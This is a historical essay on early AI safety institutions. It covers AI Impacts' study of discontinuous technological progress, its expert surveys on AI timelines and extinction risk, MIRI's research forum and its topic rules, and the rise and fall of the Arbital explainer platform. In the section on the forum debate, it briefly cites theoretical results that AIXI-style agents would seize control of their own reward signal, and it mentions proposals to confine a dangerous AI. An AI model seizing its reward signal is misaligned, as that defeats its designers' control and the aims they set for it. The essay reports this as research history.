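People in AI safety disagreed about whether cheap hardware would lead to gradual progress or a sudden leap. A leap would probably shift more power to whoever made it and leave less time to react. In February 2015, AI Impacts published the first version of its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a study of how often other technologies have leapt.

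AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the past trend predicts, and measures its size in years. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years, but they took 5, so the invention arrived 95 years early. A jump of 10 to 100 years counts as moderate, and anything bigger counts as large. AI Impacts also judged case by case whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it, and called jumps that passed this test "robust".

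They found examples partly by paying for them. According to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, the project offered between $50 and $500 for a strong historical case, so a stranger with a good idea about steamships could contribute without belonging to any research group. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* puts the number of suggestions at around ninety. The researchers turned some of them into 21 case studies covering 38 trends, of which these are a selection:

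| Development | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Eli Whitney's cotton gin, 1793 | Cotton ginned per person per day | 10 to 25 |
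| Penicillin | US deaths from syphilis | None over 10 |
| Chess programs, 1984 to 2018 | Rating of the best program | None over 10 |
| AlexNet, an influential neural network | Error rate in image recognition | None over 10 |

Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust, affecting 12 trends, or 32%. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so they treat this share as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

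Whether progress looks sudden depends heavily on how it is measured. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. It found jumps in 13 of 16 trends in product features, such as the height of a building, but in only 2 of 6 trends in measures closer to a product's purpose, such as cotton ginned per day, and none of those jumps was large. An AI system could jump ahead on one test without suddenly becoming more useful or more dangerous overall.

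How early an advance appears also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early on a hyperbolic curve, which also fits the history. For AlexNet, the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results, which is little data for estimating a trend.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses this history as a starting point. Large jumps in an existing trend are rare, so someone who expects one around AGI should have a specific reason. The count excludes cases where a measure rises from zero for the first time, because any such rise would be an infinite jump. AI Impacts handles those cases separately. The base rate therefore leaves out the case that matters to someone who thinks of general intelligence as something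 a machine either has or lacks. It is more useful against someone who expects a leap merely because technology often surprises people.

Work on the study ran from 2015 to at least 2019, when the team tried to make its methods consistent. The last substantial update came in April 2020, so readers in 2017 had only an unfinished version. The team warns that many minor errors probably remain. The revisable format attracted some outside checking from Nuño Sempere, who independently investigated jumps in ship size and in the time needed to sail around the world, and is credited on the page.

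### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

The project's best-known work was a 2016 survey by Grace and her colleagues of researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of those invited, 352 took part. The resulting paper, "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?", appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018, as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* records. In *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025), Grace says the 2016 response rate was somewhat higher than the 15% she got in 2023.

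The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents estimated the date by which HLMI would have a given probability, while others estimated its probability within a given number of years. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

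The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. The forecast was 77 years later than the one for every task, a gap Yudkowsky cited in his essay on fire alarms. It's hard to see how both dates could be right. Surgery is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people ought to be able to do surgery. As LessWrong readers suggested, the order of the questions may explain some of the gap. But if question order can move a forecast by decades, the respondents probably didn't have firm beliefs about the date.

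### From 2022 to the results of September 2026

Grace repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions stayed nearly identical, so the dates can be compared:

| Survey | Respondents | Median date for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
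| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

(A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), gives 2060 for the 2022 survey.) The forecast date hardly changed for six years, then moved earlier by twelve years in fourteen months. The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the added venues held views similar to the rest, so the larger sample probably doesn't explain the change.

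The team collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The median date for automating all occupations was 2098, still 56 years after the date for HLMI. According to Portfolio, the team doesn't know why the gap is so large, but thinks different definitions and wording may explain part of it.

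The 2024 respondents gave a median probability of 10% that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, up from 5% the year before. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can double when a fairly small group switches from 5% to 10%.

Asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose faster than the current pace, 34% chose slower, and 29% chose the current pace. They agreed more about safety research, with 72% wanting more of it. False information was a substantial or extreme concern for 83%, compared with 46% for AI with badly chosen goals.

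### Framing and non-response

The gap between tasks and occupations is the best-known example of a framing effect, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists such effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys generally. Grace replies that her team deliberately asks about the same topic in several ways, gives each version to a random group and reports the differences. This is good practice, since most surveys that use a single wording can't show how much the wording mattered, but it doesn't settle whether 2042 or 2098 is more credible. Changes over time are more reliable, because the same wording produced earlier dates each time.

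The other main criticism is that researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to respond. A reader called lilly raised it on the EA Forum under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), arguing that 15% is a low response rate and that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened a survey about its future.

In the FAQ, Grace answers with several checks on the 2023 data. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. About 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. In the worst case she considers, the 5% who dropped out and the 5% of the rest who skipped the question were all the least worried. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the answers she received, which is still 5%.

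Those figures cover people who began the survey. Grace's best evidence about the much larger number who ignored it comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part because of a passion for AI safety, and their median was also 5%. Some groups responded less often, but the effects went in different directions. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, while people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often but saw more risk.

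This makes it hard to believe that a few committed worriers produced the 5% figure. It is weaker evidence for the exact number, because a median that stays at 5% under such different assumptions may also stay there when the sample is moderately biased. The newest survey also probably includes too few of the people building the most advanced systems, because leading AI companies publish less at these venues than they used to.

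Grace doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable. She thinks they matter because people used to say that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and the survey answers, even if only roughly right, show that this was false.

In December 2024, AI Impacts published a report by Tom Adamczewski on how to analyze the timeline forecasts (AI Impacts, 2024). The same month, the project's blog announced a reanalysis of the 2023 data and released open-source code, so other people can also check the analysis (the post is listed in the AI Impacts archive).

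### Where the survey traveled

According to Grace, the 2016 paper was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017. The project had recently been able to afford only one part-time researcher. In 2024 *TIME* included Grace in its coverage of influential people in AI, where Pillay (2024) credited her with giving the public some sense of what AI researchers expect. In the autumn of 2026, Portfolio reported the new results in Hungary, and SMARTmania reported them in the Czech Republic in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The SMARTmania article covered a set of interviews with AI company staff and cited the survey as a broader sample alongside them.

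Other studies reused the questions as well. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapts the extinction question for an audience at Harvard, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, so the comparison also shows how much self-selection can affect results. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asks 241 AI models the same question and warns that their answers probably reflect their training data, including published expert polls.

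Unlike the brain estimate, the survey gave journalists one number from hundreds or thousands of qualified people, its first paper had been accepted by a journal, and each new edition gave the press a reason to cover it again. None of this required anyone to visit the website. So AI Impacts, which was designed around pages that keep changing, got most of its attention from a fixed paper and its sequels. The project's specialization didn't prevent this attention, but readers mainly saw a few headline figures, and few of them will ever open the FAQ that contains the checks on those figures.

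The site has since moved in the same direction, and its front page now puts the survey first. That page describes the 2024 edition as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although it also lists the 2023 edition, which had 1,198 more respondents. Most of the research pages from before 2023 are on a separate wiki. The discontinuity study had four main authors. Grace still leads AI Impacts, which lists the other three as past contributors.

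## How IAFF chose its topics and members, 2014 to 2015

Anyone could read IAFF, MIRI's forum for mathematical research, but newcomers needed approval from existing members to write there. AI Impacts, by contrast, offered to pay outsiders for good examples of sudden progress.

### From mailing list to public forum

Vladimir Slepnev, who had posted Drescher's problem on LessWrong in 2011, first prompted the forum's creation. Benja Fallenstein, co-author of MIRI's research agenda, set it up with Elliott Jin's help. Fallenstein opened it in November 2014 without a name and asked users to suggest one.

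MIRI had a backlog of results. Fallenstein explained that the mathematics wasn't hard to write up, but that explaining why a result mattered, which a stand-alone report needed, was difficult. On a forum whose readers already knew the background, the researchers could skip much of that explanation, though this made the posts harder for newcomers to follow. An early user warned that people take a long time to read and answer mathematics, and asked contributors not to be discouraged if nobody seemed to be responding.

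For the first few months, only invited users could write on the forum, mainly former members of the closed email list it replaced. MIRI later described the forum as "privately active" in this period, but anyone who knew the address could read the posts, so the public no longer depended on someone to relay ideas from the list.

MIRI announced the forum's public launch on 18 March 2015. Histories of the field give different dates for the launch because the forum started in two stages, with the first posts in 2014 and the opening to new contributors in 2015. Timelines Wiki lists the launch under 2014, while Pablo (2022), an editor of the EA Forum's wiki, puts it at "around 2015".

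The announcement listed eight of the posts already on the site. Three MIRI researchers, Fallenstein, Soares and Patrick LaVictoire, had written five of them, and Slepnev, Christiano and Benson-Tilsen had written one each. MIRI's *April 2015 newsletter* (2015) advertised three digests with links to recent work, for readers who had missed the months when the site was private. LaVictoire and Fallenstein wrote two of these, and Jessica Taylor, who was working for MIRI while studying for a master's degree in AI, wrote the third.

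### How a newcomer got in

The organizers took advice from David Zureick-Brown and Anton Geraschenko, founders of MathOverflow, a site where research mathematicians answer each other's questions. They borrowed its system of tiers, in which users gain privileges as they prove themselves, and hoped to match its standard of moderation. They wanted selected people to hold discussions on the forum, with everyone else able to watch and members helping to decide who else could join.

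Suppose a graduate student in logic finds the forum in April 2015 and has an idea about logical uncertainty. She can't post it there, so she writes it up on her own blog, signs up with her Facebook account, and submits a link with a title, as on Hacker News. At first, only she and the members can see the link. Once one member clicks "Like", members can reply, but the public still can't see the link. A second member's Like makes it public.

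A contributor whose link collected Likes didn't automatically become a member. The administrators first had to decide that she had linked to good original work of her own. She could then write posts and comments directly and Like other people's. A link to somebody else's paper could also collect Likes, but it wouldn't earn her membership. Before the launch, the organizers hadn't settled how many good links a contributor needed. They promised an invitation in one place to people who had posted "a few", and implied in another that one good piece might be enough.

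The student needs only two Likes, but they must come from a small group of specialists. LessWrong also required a few points of karma before a user could post, which any reader with an account could give. The specialists are much better placed to judge whether her idea makes sense. If none of them opens the link, though, she gets no answer and can't tell whether they thought the idea was poor or never looked at it. MathOverflow is more open at this first step, because anyone can ask a question there without a member's approval.

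Some newcomers described their difficulties in the launch thread on LessWrong, *New forum for MIRI research*. One had posted a link that got the two Likes it needed to become public. The newcomer's reply to a comment on it was hidden from anyone who wasn't logged in, so the public saw only part of the conversation. The newcomer thought that replies under an approved link should appear automatically, and that hiding new people's comments in general might put them off. An organizer called the first suggestion "a good feature request".

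The Facebook requirement caused more trouble. The organizers had chosen it as an easy way to keep out spam. A commenter from Oxford had no Facebook account and knew many productive people there who had decided against having one, including "Nick and Anders", presumably Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute. If so, Bostrom couldn't have signed up in the ordinary way, even though the forum's welcome post recommended his book *Superintelligence* to newcomers. LaVictoire agreed that a Google login was a high priority, but the forum was short of developer time.

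### Leaving LessWrong

Fallenstein's first reason for a separate site was that this research had never been entirely on topic at LessWrong. Another reason, according to the launch thread, was that academic researchers who followed a recommendation to LessWrong wondered why people were discussing polyamory, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and Harry Potter on the same site as decision theory. People discussed Harry Potter there largely because Yudkowsky had written fan fiction about him.

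It is easy to believe that this happened. Nobody in the thread gave a number, though, or named an academic who had lost interest in the research because of the company it kept. The anecdote is a reason for giving mathematics its own address, but it doesn't justify restricting who can write there, since an open forum with strict topic rules would have spared visitors the cryonics too. (It wouldn't have spared them every in-joke. One of the eight posts in MIRI's announcement was Fallenstein's "Utility indifference and infinite improbability drives", which takes its drive from Douglas Adams.)

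One LessWrong user saw a drawback for people who weren't going to post theorems. The user was interested in the risks from superintelligence but doubted that MIRI's work was tractable, and had friends who might become donors. The user asked where such people should now put their questions, and whether everyone at MIRI had left LessWrong for good. An organizer replied that LessWrong was still a great place for those subjects, and hoped to post some of the more digestible forum work there. Three months later, Soares held his long question session on the EA Forum.

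### What members could discuss

Anything in MIRI's research agenda was on topic, from decision theory to corrigibility. Mathematical groundwork for self-modifying agents, the abstract properties of goal systems, and simplified, workable models of the agenda's problems were also on topic.

The list of unwelcome subjects went through three versions. All of them included existential risks, effective altruism and human rationality, which were much of what people discussed on LessWrong and the EA Forum. They differed in how they treated machine learning and informal argument:

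| Version | Machine learning | Informal work | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft shown to members before the launch | "Recent advances" off topic | Not mentioned | If specifically connected to a relevant topic |
| Public launch | "Recent advances" off topic | Off topic if nobody could yet usefully formalize it | None stated |
| After complaints on LessWrong | "General advances" off topic | "Non-technical philosophizing" off topic | If directly applied to a more relevant area |

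The launch wording on informal work would have been a bad rule, because people have to discuss a problem loosely and try out examples before anyone can formalize it. One commenter pointed out that readers could take the sentence as a ban on such discussion, and that it might encourage "cargo cult formalization", in which people put a vague idea into symbols so that it qualifies. Another noted that the rule also seemed to exclude OpenCog, an existing AGI design without a unified formal model, even if someone presented experimental data about it. LaVictoire, who had wanted to admit half-formalized topics all along, asked for better wording and changed the sentence.

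The edit also restored an exception that members had seen in the draft. This was important for machine learning, because someone who read only the launch version could reasonably conclude that the forum had banned the topic, even though it was the main way of building AI.

### The argument over machine learning

One reader did conclude that, and wished the organizers well in their "anti-rationalist ivory tower". Another raised the same worry more gently, saying the wording could drive away AI researchers who cared about safety and wanted to talk mainly about that.

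LaVictoire answered that the forum had to be about groundwork for safety methods that would still work for a smarter-than-human AI, and that people could discuss the latest techniques in many other places. The angry critic disagreed, believing that safety research wouldn't arise separately from AI research and that there was nowhere to discuss practical safety.

Taylor then explained that, as she read the rule, a post arguing that deep learning systems can or can't learn human values would be on topic, but a report of their scores on a standard test wouldn't be. She had already written a post on what statistical learning theory implies for safety. This answers most of the complaint about the rule, but the critic also objected to MIRI's whole approach.

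The critic cited the recommendation systems at Google and Facebook, which were probably showing whisky ads to alcoholics. A system whose suggestions respected its makers' values would do some good immediately, and building it would teach engineers things a theorist wouldn't think of. Taylor said value learning on this small scale would be on topic too. She agreed that practical applications would attract interest and money, though she didn't see many yet.

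They disagreed more seriously about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. The critic concluded that all the difficulty of AGI lies in the practical details, and that time spent on such models was probably wasted. Taylor replied that making an AI safe should be easier with unlimited computing power, so researchers who can't solve even that version will have little to say about the harder one. The critic answered that unlimited computing power makes everything easier, but nobody has it.

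Another commenter cited results that count against the critic. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that some agents modeled on AIXI would seize control of their own reward signal. The next year Bill Hibbard gave conditions under which an agent would avoid this. Studying machines that nobody can build did therefore reveal a general way for agents to go wrong. It is much less clear whether this approach can also find solutions that work on real machines. Taylor herself said that having to scale an idea down later makes problems such as logical uncertainty a lot harder.

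Both sides also appealed to the history of computing. Taylor cited Alan Turing, who worked out the basics of computer science before sufficiently general computers existed. The critic replied that Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose machine nearly a century earlier, and another commenter added Konrad Zuse, who built a working computer for practical purposes, perhaps without having heard of Turing. The critic's side has the better examples. But in its agenda, MIRI had insisted on theory first only where mistakes can kill people, and a poor understanding of Babbage's machine couldn't have killed anyone.

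The critic expected the first AGI to be a hodgepodge of special-purpose techniques with no resemblance to AIXI. Taylor's best reply was that a safety researcher may not need to know how such techniques work. A programmer can use a sorting routine knowing only that it returns a sorted list. Similarly, a researcher could assume a component that makes accurate predictions on data like its training data, and design a safe system around it, however that component works. This works as long as the assumption holds, but Taylor noted the danger of relying on past performance when the context shifts. A superintelligence might face decisions for which it has no training data.

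The other commenter on Zuse thought that neural networks would keep improving as computers got faster, and that theory would follow. That is roughly what happened over the next decade. It supports the critic's claim that advanced AI wouldn't look like AIXI, but it fits poorly with the hodgepodge idea, since one family of methods now handles a very wide range of tasks.

The critic also expected AGI in 10 to 15 years, between 2025 and 2030, and argued that a theory-first programme is useless until it is nearly finished. Taylor thought AGI was fairly unlikely to arrive that soon, and another commenter preferred a median estimate close to 2070. AI researchers' forecasts in AI Impacts' surveys have since moved towards the critic's date. Taylor agreed that partial solutions would be worth having in case AGI came early, but admitted that she didn't know a good way to produce them. This was the weakest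 part of MIRI's case, because a programme that needs decades would have little to offer if AGI arrived sooner.

The critic wanted MIRI to instead study ways to confine a dangerous AI, and AI systems that work as tools without pursuing their own goals. Taylor said Stuart Armstrong was already working on some of the confinement problems on the forum. In another copy of *New forum for MIRI research*, a reader responded to the tool proposal by asking how the critic would stop other people from building agents.

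By the end, Taylor thought that she and the critic agreed on quite a lot, including that current algorithms should inform a significant part of safety research. She thought they disagreed about the value of solutions that assume unlimited computing power, which the critic considered almost entirely useless and she considered quite useful. The forum's later contents mostly fit her reading of the topic rule. LaVictoire's "Modeling goal stability in machine learning" was among the eight posts in the launch announcement, and in its June 2017 newsletter MIRI (2017) listed a new forum post by Taylor on its research agenda for advanced machine learning systems.

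However, these posts came from people at MIRI, who didn't need the welcome page to know what was allowed. The posts therefore don't show whether the gentler commenter was right to worry that outsiders read the rule and never signed up. When LessWrong's developers were preparing a replacement in 2018, Raymond Arnold wrote in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that parts of the old site's design had made it harder to bring in new researchers. He also wanted a wider range of subjects, and described agent foundations as one particular paradigm.

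## The design, construction and closure of Arbital, 2015 to 2017

Arbital was a wiki and blogging platform that aimed to explain a subject to anyone, starting from whatever that person already knew. IAFF's researchers, by contrast, could leave out the background because their readers knew it. Yudkowsky designed Arbital, and a programmer called Alexei Andreev started a company to build it.

Most of what outsiders know about the company comes from an account Andreev published in 2018, after he had given up. He warned that his memory wasn't great and his dates were fuzzy, since most of the events were at least a year old. Yudkowsky and two former colleagues read the account before he posted it, so the order of events is probably right, but the figures still come from his memory.

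### Five parts

By the summer of 2015, Andreev understood Yudkowsky's plan as five problems, which they would tackle roughly in this order:

| Part | Purpose | What Arbital had |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Teach a subject through a series of pages chosen for each reader | Concept pages, prerequisites, reading paths, alternative versions |
| Debate | Keep the discussion of a question in one place and of good quality | Comments, questions and answers, claims to vote on |
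| Notifications | Tell readers and writers about edits, replies and new pages | Subscriptions to pages and users |
| Rating | Show which pages and comments are good, even when people try to cheat | Likes and votes |
| Karma | Decide how far to trust each user on each subject | Karma from likes, and plans for recognizing experts |

Andreev thought Arbital might become the next Wikipedia if the explanations worked, and might also replace the business review site Yelp if the ratings worked. Yudkowsky described the whole design in a 55-page document later that year.

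Each Arbital page covered one concept. In its comparison with Wikipedia, Arbital argued that an encyclopedia is good for basic information but bad at explaining complex ideas, and that fixing this with extra articles such as "Introduction to general relativity" doesn't scale. Arbital also wanted original research, which Wikipedia forbids, and specialist detail that Wikipedia's editors would delete as not notable.

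An author could list the concepts that a page assumed, called requisites, and the ones it taught. For every reader and every requisite, Arbital stored one of three states: not known, known, or wanted. The software could then put together a reading path, in steps that Arbital set out for its writers:

1. List the concepts the reader wants to learn, and drop any she already knows.
2. For each remaining concept, pick a page that teaches it. If two pages are equally good, take the one with fewer requisites.
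3. Look up what those pages require, and repeat the process for each requisite.
4. Put the pages in an order that teaches every concept before a later page needs it.

Suppose a reader wants to learn about integrals, and the page on them requires derivatives. If she has marked derivatives as known, she goes straight to integrals. If she hasn't, the software finds a page on derivatives, checks what that page requires, and keeps going until it reaches topics she knows. In its pitch to new users, Arbital gave the example of an experienced programmer who is learning a new language and shouldn't have to reread an explanation of what a function is.

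All of this depended on the authors. The software had no way to check whether a page marked as teaching derivatives really taught them, and if nobody had written a page on derivatives, there was nothing to put in the path.

A page could also have several versions, called lenses, which appeared as tabs. A page on uncountable sets might have a long explanation in words and a short one in notation for people with a strong mathematical background. A writer who thought an existing page couldn't be fixed could write a rival lens, and if readers liked it better, it could become the main version. But Arbital told writers not to create a lens because they disagreed with a page's conclusion. They could instead vote against the conclusion or write a separate page.

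Andreev (2015), in *Arbital features*, described two kinds of vote. Readers gave a probability for a factual proposition, such as "Vitamin D helps prevent cancer", and marked how far they agreed with a proposal, such as "Countries with unstable currencies should switch to Bitcoin". Everyone could see how each reader had voted. Likes were separate, so a reader could like a well-argued page about climate change and still think it was wrong. Readers could also hover over a link to see a summary of the page it led to. Andreev, commenting as alexei in 2018, said he missed these summaries and the votable claims more than any other features.

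### One reader and Bayes' rule

Arbital's showpiece was a guide to Bayes' rule, the law of probability for working out how much to revise a belief on seeing new evidence. *Bayes' rule* opens by having readers choose which of four descriptions fits them best. Those who want a basic understanding get three pages, and those who also want to know why people consider the rule so important get eight. Readers who want everything get twelve pages, and those who read algebra easily and are in a hurry get a single condensed page.

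A reader who chooses the basics starts with *Frequency diagrams*, where Soares (2016) asks her to imagine that she is a nurse testing 100 students for an invented illness called Diseasitis. Twenty of the students are sick. The test turns black for 90% of the sick students and 30% of the healthy ones. The problem is to find how likely it is that a student whose test turns black is sick.

She can count 18 black results among the 20 sick students and 24 among the 80 healthy ones. Of these 42 black results, 18, or about 43%, belong to sick students. Many people expect a much higher figure from a test that catches 90% of cases. She then tries the opposite result on the page. Two sick students and 56 healthy ones test negative, so a student who tests negative has a 2 in 58 chance of being sick, about 3.4%.

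At the bottom she reads that a faster way of solving the problem comes next. A visitor whose path doesn't lead there sees a sentence with a link instead. The next page has a similar switch near the top. She sees a reminder of the Diseasitis problem because she came from the first page, while anyone else sees the problem in full.

*Waterfall diagrams and relative odds* (Yudkowsky, 2016) replaces the students with water. Each second, 20 gallons of red water and 80 gallons of blue water approach a waterfall, and 90% of the red and 30% of the blue reach the pool below. The reader can ignore the gallons and use only ratios. Red and blue start at 1 to 4, and red water is three times as likely to reach the pool, so the pool holds 3 parts red to 4 parts blue, which is again 43% red. The reader then tries the method on a batch of widgets. One in ten is bad, and bad widgets are three times as likely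 to give off sparks. The odds that a sparking widget is bad are 1 to 9 multiplied by 3 to 1, which is 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%.

Her last page gives the general rule. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, writes it as

prior odds × relative likelihoods = posterior odds

and proves it. With the Diseasitis numbers, the proof is short. Multiplying 0.20 by 0.90 gives 0.18, the share of all students who are sick and have a black result. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.30 gives 0.24, the share who are healthy and have one. Dividing both by 0.42, the share of all students with a black result, turns them into the two probabilities she wants, 0.43 and 0.57, and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. The page also explains why only the ratio matters. A test that turns black for 60% of sick people and 20% of healthy ones is just as strong evidence, when it turns black, as one with rates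 of 90% and 30%.

Readers who chose a longer path would see a message on this page congratulating them and suggesting a break. The guide's closing page thanks readers and invites them to help write more mathematics for Arbital. In a note there, an editor complains that the software listed the proof of Bayes' rule as a requisite, when it should have determined automatically that the path needed a proof.

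Some readers got stuck in places the writers probably hadn't expected. One commenter on the waterfall page couldn't see where the first 3 in 3 / (3 + 4) came from, then worked it out in the same comment. Another insisted that the ratio of 18 to 24 should be 18 to 42, which confuses odds with a fraction of the total. Eric Rogstad, who worked for Arbital, thought "isomorphic" was too hard a word for beginners, and the page now says "structurally identical".

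Andreev recalled that lots of people read the guide and loved it, but he couldn't tell whether Arbital's format had helped or whether Yudkowsky was just good at explaining things. An outside blogger did credit the format in *Back to Basics* (2018), after looking up Yudkowsky's older essay on the subject for a friend and finding a notice at the top of *Bayes’ Theorem* that directed readers to the Arbital guide instead. The blogger liked that readers could report their prior experience and get an explanation adjusted to it, but also liked the diagrams and repeated explanations, which any good textbook could offer. To separate the two effects, Arbital would have had to give some readers the same text in a fixed order and compare what they learned with what other readers learned.

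### From the pitch to the private beta

Yudkowsky first pitched the project in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked into earlier attempts to organize knowledge online, found that basically all of them were dead, and turned him down. In January 2015 Andreev still had no better idea for a startup, and he reasoned that at worst he would make a tool useful to Yudkowsky. The two began work, with Yudkowsky deciding what the product should do and Andreev writing all the code.

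Andreev expected to have something to show after a few months, but the date kept slipping. When he described the project to people around April, they were lukewarm. He wanted to release a small version quickly and learn from the people who used it. Yudkowsky thought people couldn't give useful opinions on something they had never seen, and said he could bring in users once the product was ready.

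Arbital opened to MIRI as a private beta at the end of 2015. Andreev hoped that somebody other than Yudkowsky would finally use it, but other people at MIRI started only slowly, after many months. Some features had no users at all, including a question-and-answer system that he found hard to test because nobody was asking questions.

### Mathematics and money in 2016

Yudkowsky and Andreev mainly wanted to explain AI safety, but they worried that a site only about AI safety, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would never win general acceptance. So when Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined around April 2016, the company turned to intuitive explanations of mathematics.

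People told the team they would love such a site, but Andreev eventually realized that they wanted to read the explanations and that almost nobody would spend the time writing them. The team invited contributors, held a writing party, and ran a chat channel with the help of Eric Bruylant, who had experience with Wikipedia's community. At the peak, about a dozen regulars each wrote a few pages a week. Andreev remembered 50 to 200 readers a day, mostly from the notice on Yudkowsky's old Bayes essay. Soares contributed a guide to logarithms, but few people could write that well, and even fewer had time to do it for free.

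In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors. Most invested because of Yudkowsky, though a few knew Andreev. The plan for making a return was vague. In a footnote that December, the company said it would build something valuable, attract lots of users, and then find a way to make money from them. A commenter with startup experience later noted that Andreev's long account hardly mentioned revenue. Andreev replied that they had planned to make a lot of money, but that too many steps separated what they were building from the point where anyone would pay.

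By the time the money arrived, the team had decided that things weren't going well. They depended on Yudkowsky to choose features and say how each should work. He wasn't in the office every day, and when they guessed what he wanted, he often overruled them. Andreev, Rogstad and Zolayvar took over the decisions and consulted him only occasionally.

### An attempt to replace LessWrong

After about a month of deliberation, the three gave up on building a community around mathematics and moved on to discussion. People would blog on Arbital and make a separate page for each claim they argued about. Readers would vote on the claims, and other bloggers could reuse them, so anyone could see where people agreed.

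Anna Salamon, who advised the company, had recently argued on LessWrong that the site's decline had left its community without a common place to talk. In *Arbital as single conversational locus*, Andreev and Bruylant, writing as alexei and Eric B (2016), offered Arbital as that place. They complained that the same debate now took place on dozens of sites, each of which captured only a few of the relevant arguments. They also wanted to help newcomers. LessWrong used to send confused beginners to read the sequences, whereas Arbital could link to the one concept a beginner was missing.

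The Arbital team guessed that LessWrong would eventually become an archive, with Arbital as its official replacement. Elsewhere, Arbital denied that replacing LessWrong was an explicit goal, but offered to import the old posts if the community wanted to move. Its new section, Arbital Labs, admitted only a few people at a time because the team feared an "Eternal September", an internet term for a flood of newcomers who overwhelm a site's customs. People who hadn't been admitted could publish their own pages, but the team didn't promise to show those pages to anyone. Slow growth is a sensible way to protect a small group's standards, but it is poorly suited to winning over a scattered community, since people had little reason to leave their blogs for a site where most of their friends couldn't comment.

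Early in 2017 Andreev burned out and spent a month playing video games. He came back convinced that the discussion plan wouldn't work. He thought almost everyone wanted better debates online, but hardly anyone, himself included, would do extra work to get them. He wanted to build a better tool for blogging, which people already did. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue as before, and they left after a discussion that Salamon mediated.

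Andreev spent the rest of the year on a second version, which he described as "Tumblr for mathematicians". Each user would have a separate channel for each interest, so a follower could read someone's posts about algebra without the ones about television. He emailed more than a hundred mathematics bloggers, and a good number replied with enthusiasm. People had also been enthusiastic about the mathematics wiki. From the summer he found it very hard to work, and he stopped at the end of the year, with the software 70% finished by his estimate. He then began closing the company and handing its software to MIRI. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* records that LessWrong took over the public pages in 2025.

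By 2018 AI safety had become more respectable, and Andreev no longer thought the subject would put people off. He said that if he worked in the area again, he would go back to Yudkowsky's original idea of a site for explaining AI safety.

### Why so few people wrote

Andreev's main explanation is that the site never had enough writers. Arbital began with too few readers to attract writers and too few good pages to attract readers. He thought the company should have persuaded established bloggers to move to the site and bring their audiences, but nobody on the team had the experience or inclination to recruit people.

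One of the people the team had approached in 2016 explained in the comments why the invitation hadn't worked. This person had promised to think about it but made only a few small edits, despite finding it, if anything, too addictive to answer questions on Math StackExchange. Someone answering a question there already has a topic, can see where the asker is confused, and usually soon receives votes and often thanks. Arbital writers had to choose a topic, guess what an unknown reader would find difficult, and expect little personal credit.

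The modular reading paths helped readers but added to the work of writing. An author who wrote one page of a sequence had to rely on other people's pages, which might be unclear or take an approach the author disliked. An author who wrote the whole sequence had to keep track of everything the reader had seen so far.

Another commenter asked how Wikipedia could exist if these objections were right, since it offers writers even less personal credit. People replied that Wikipedia can manage with a small number of contributors who have unusual motives, and that those contributors had fewer other places to go in its early years. Early contributors also faced lower standards, and one remembered joining to write about video games when hardly anyone insisted on citations. Somebody else pointed out that starting a Wikipedia page is easier because it only has to be informative, while an Arbital page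 had to teach.

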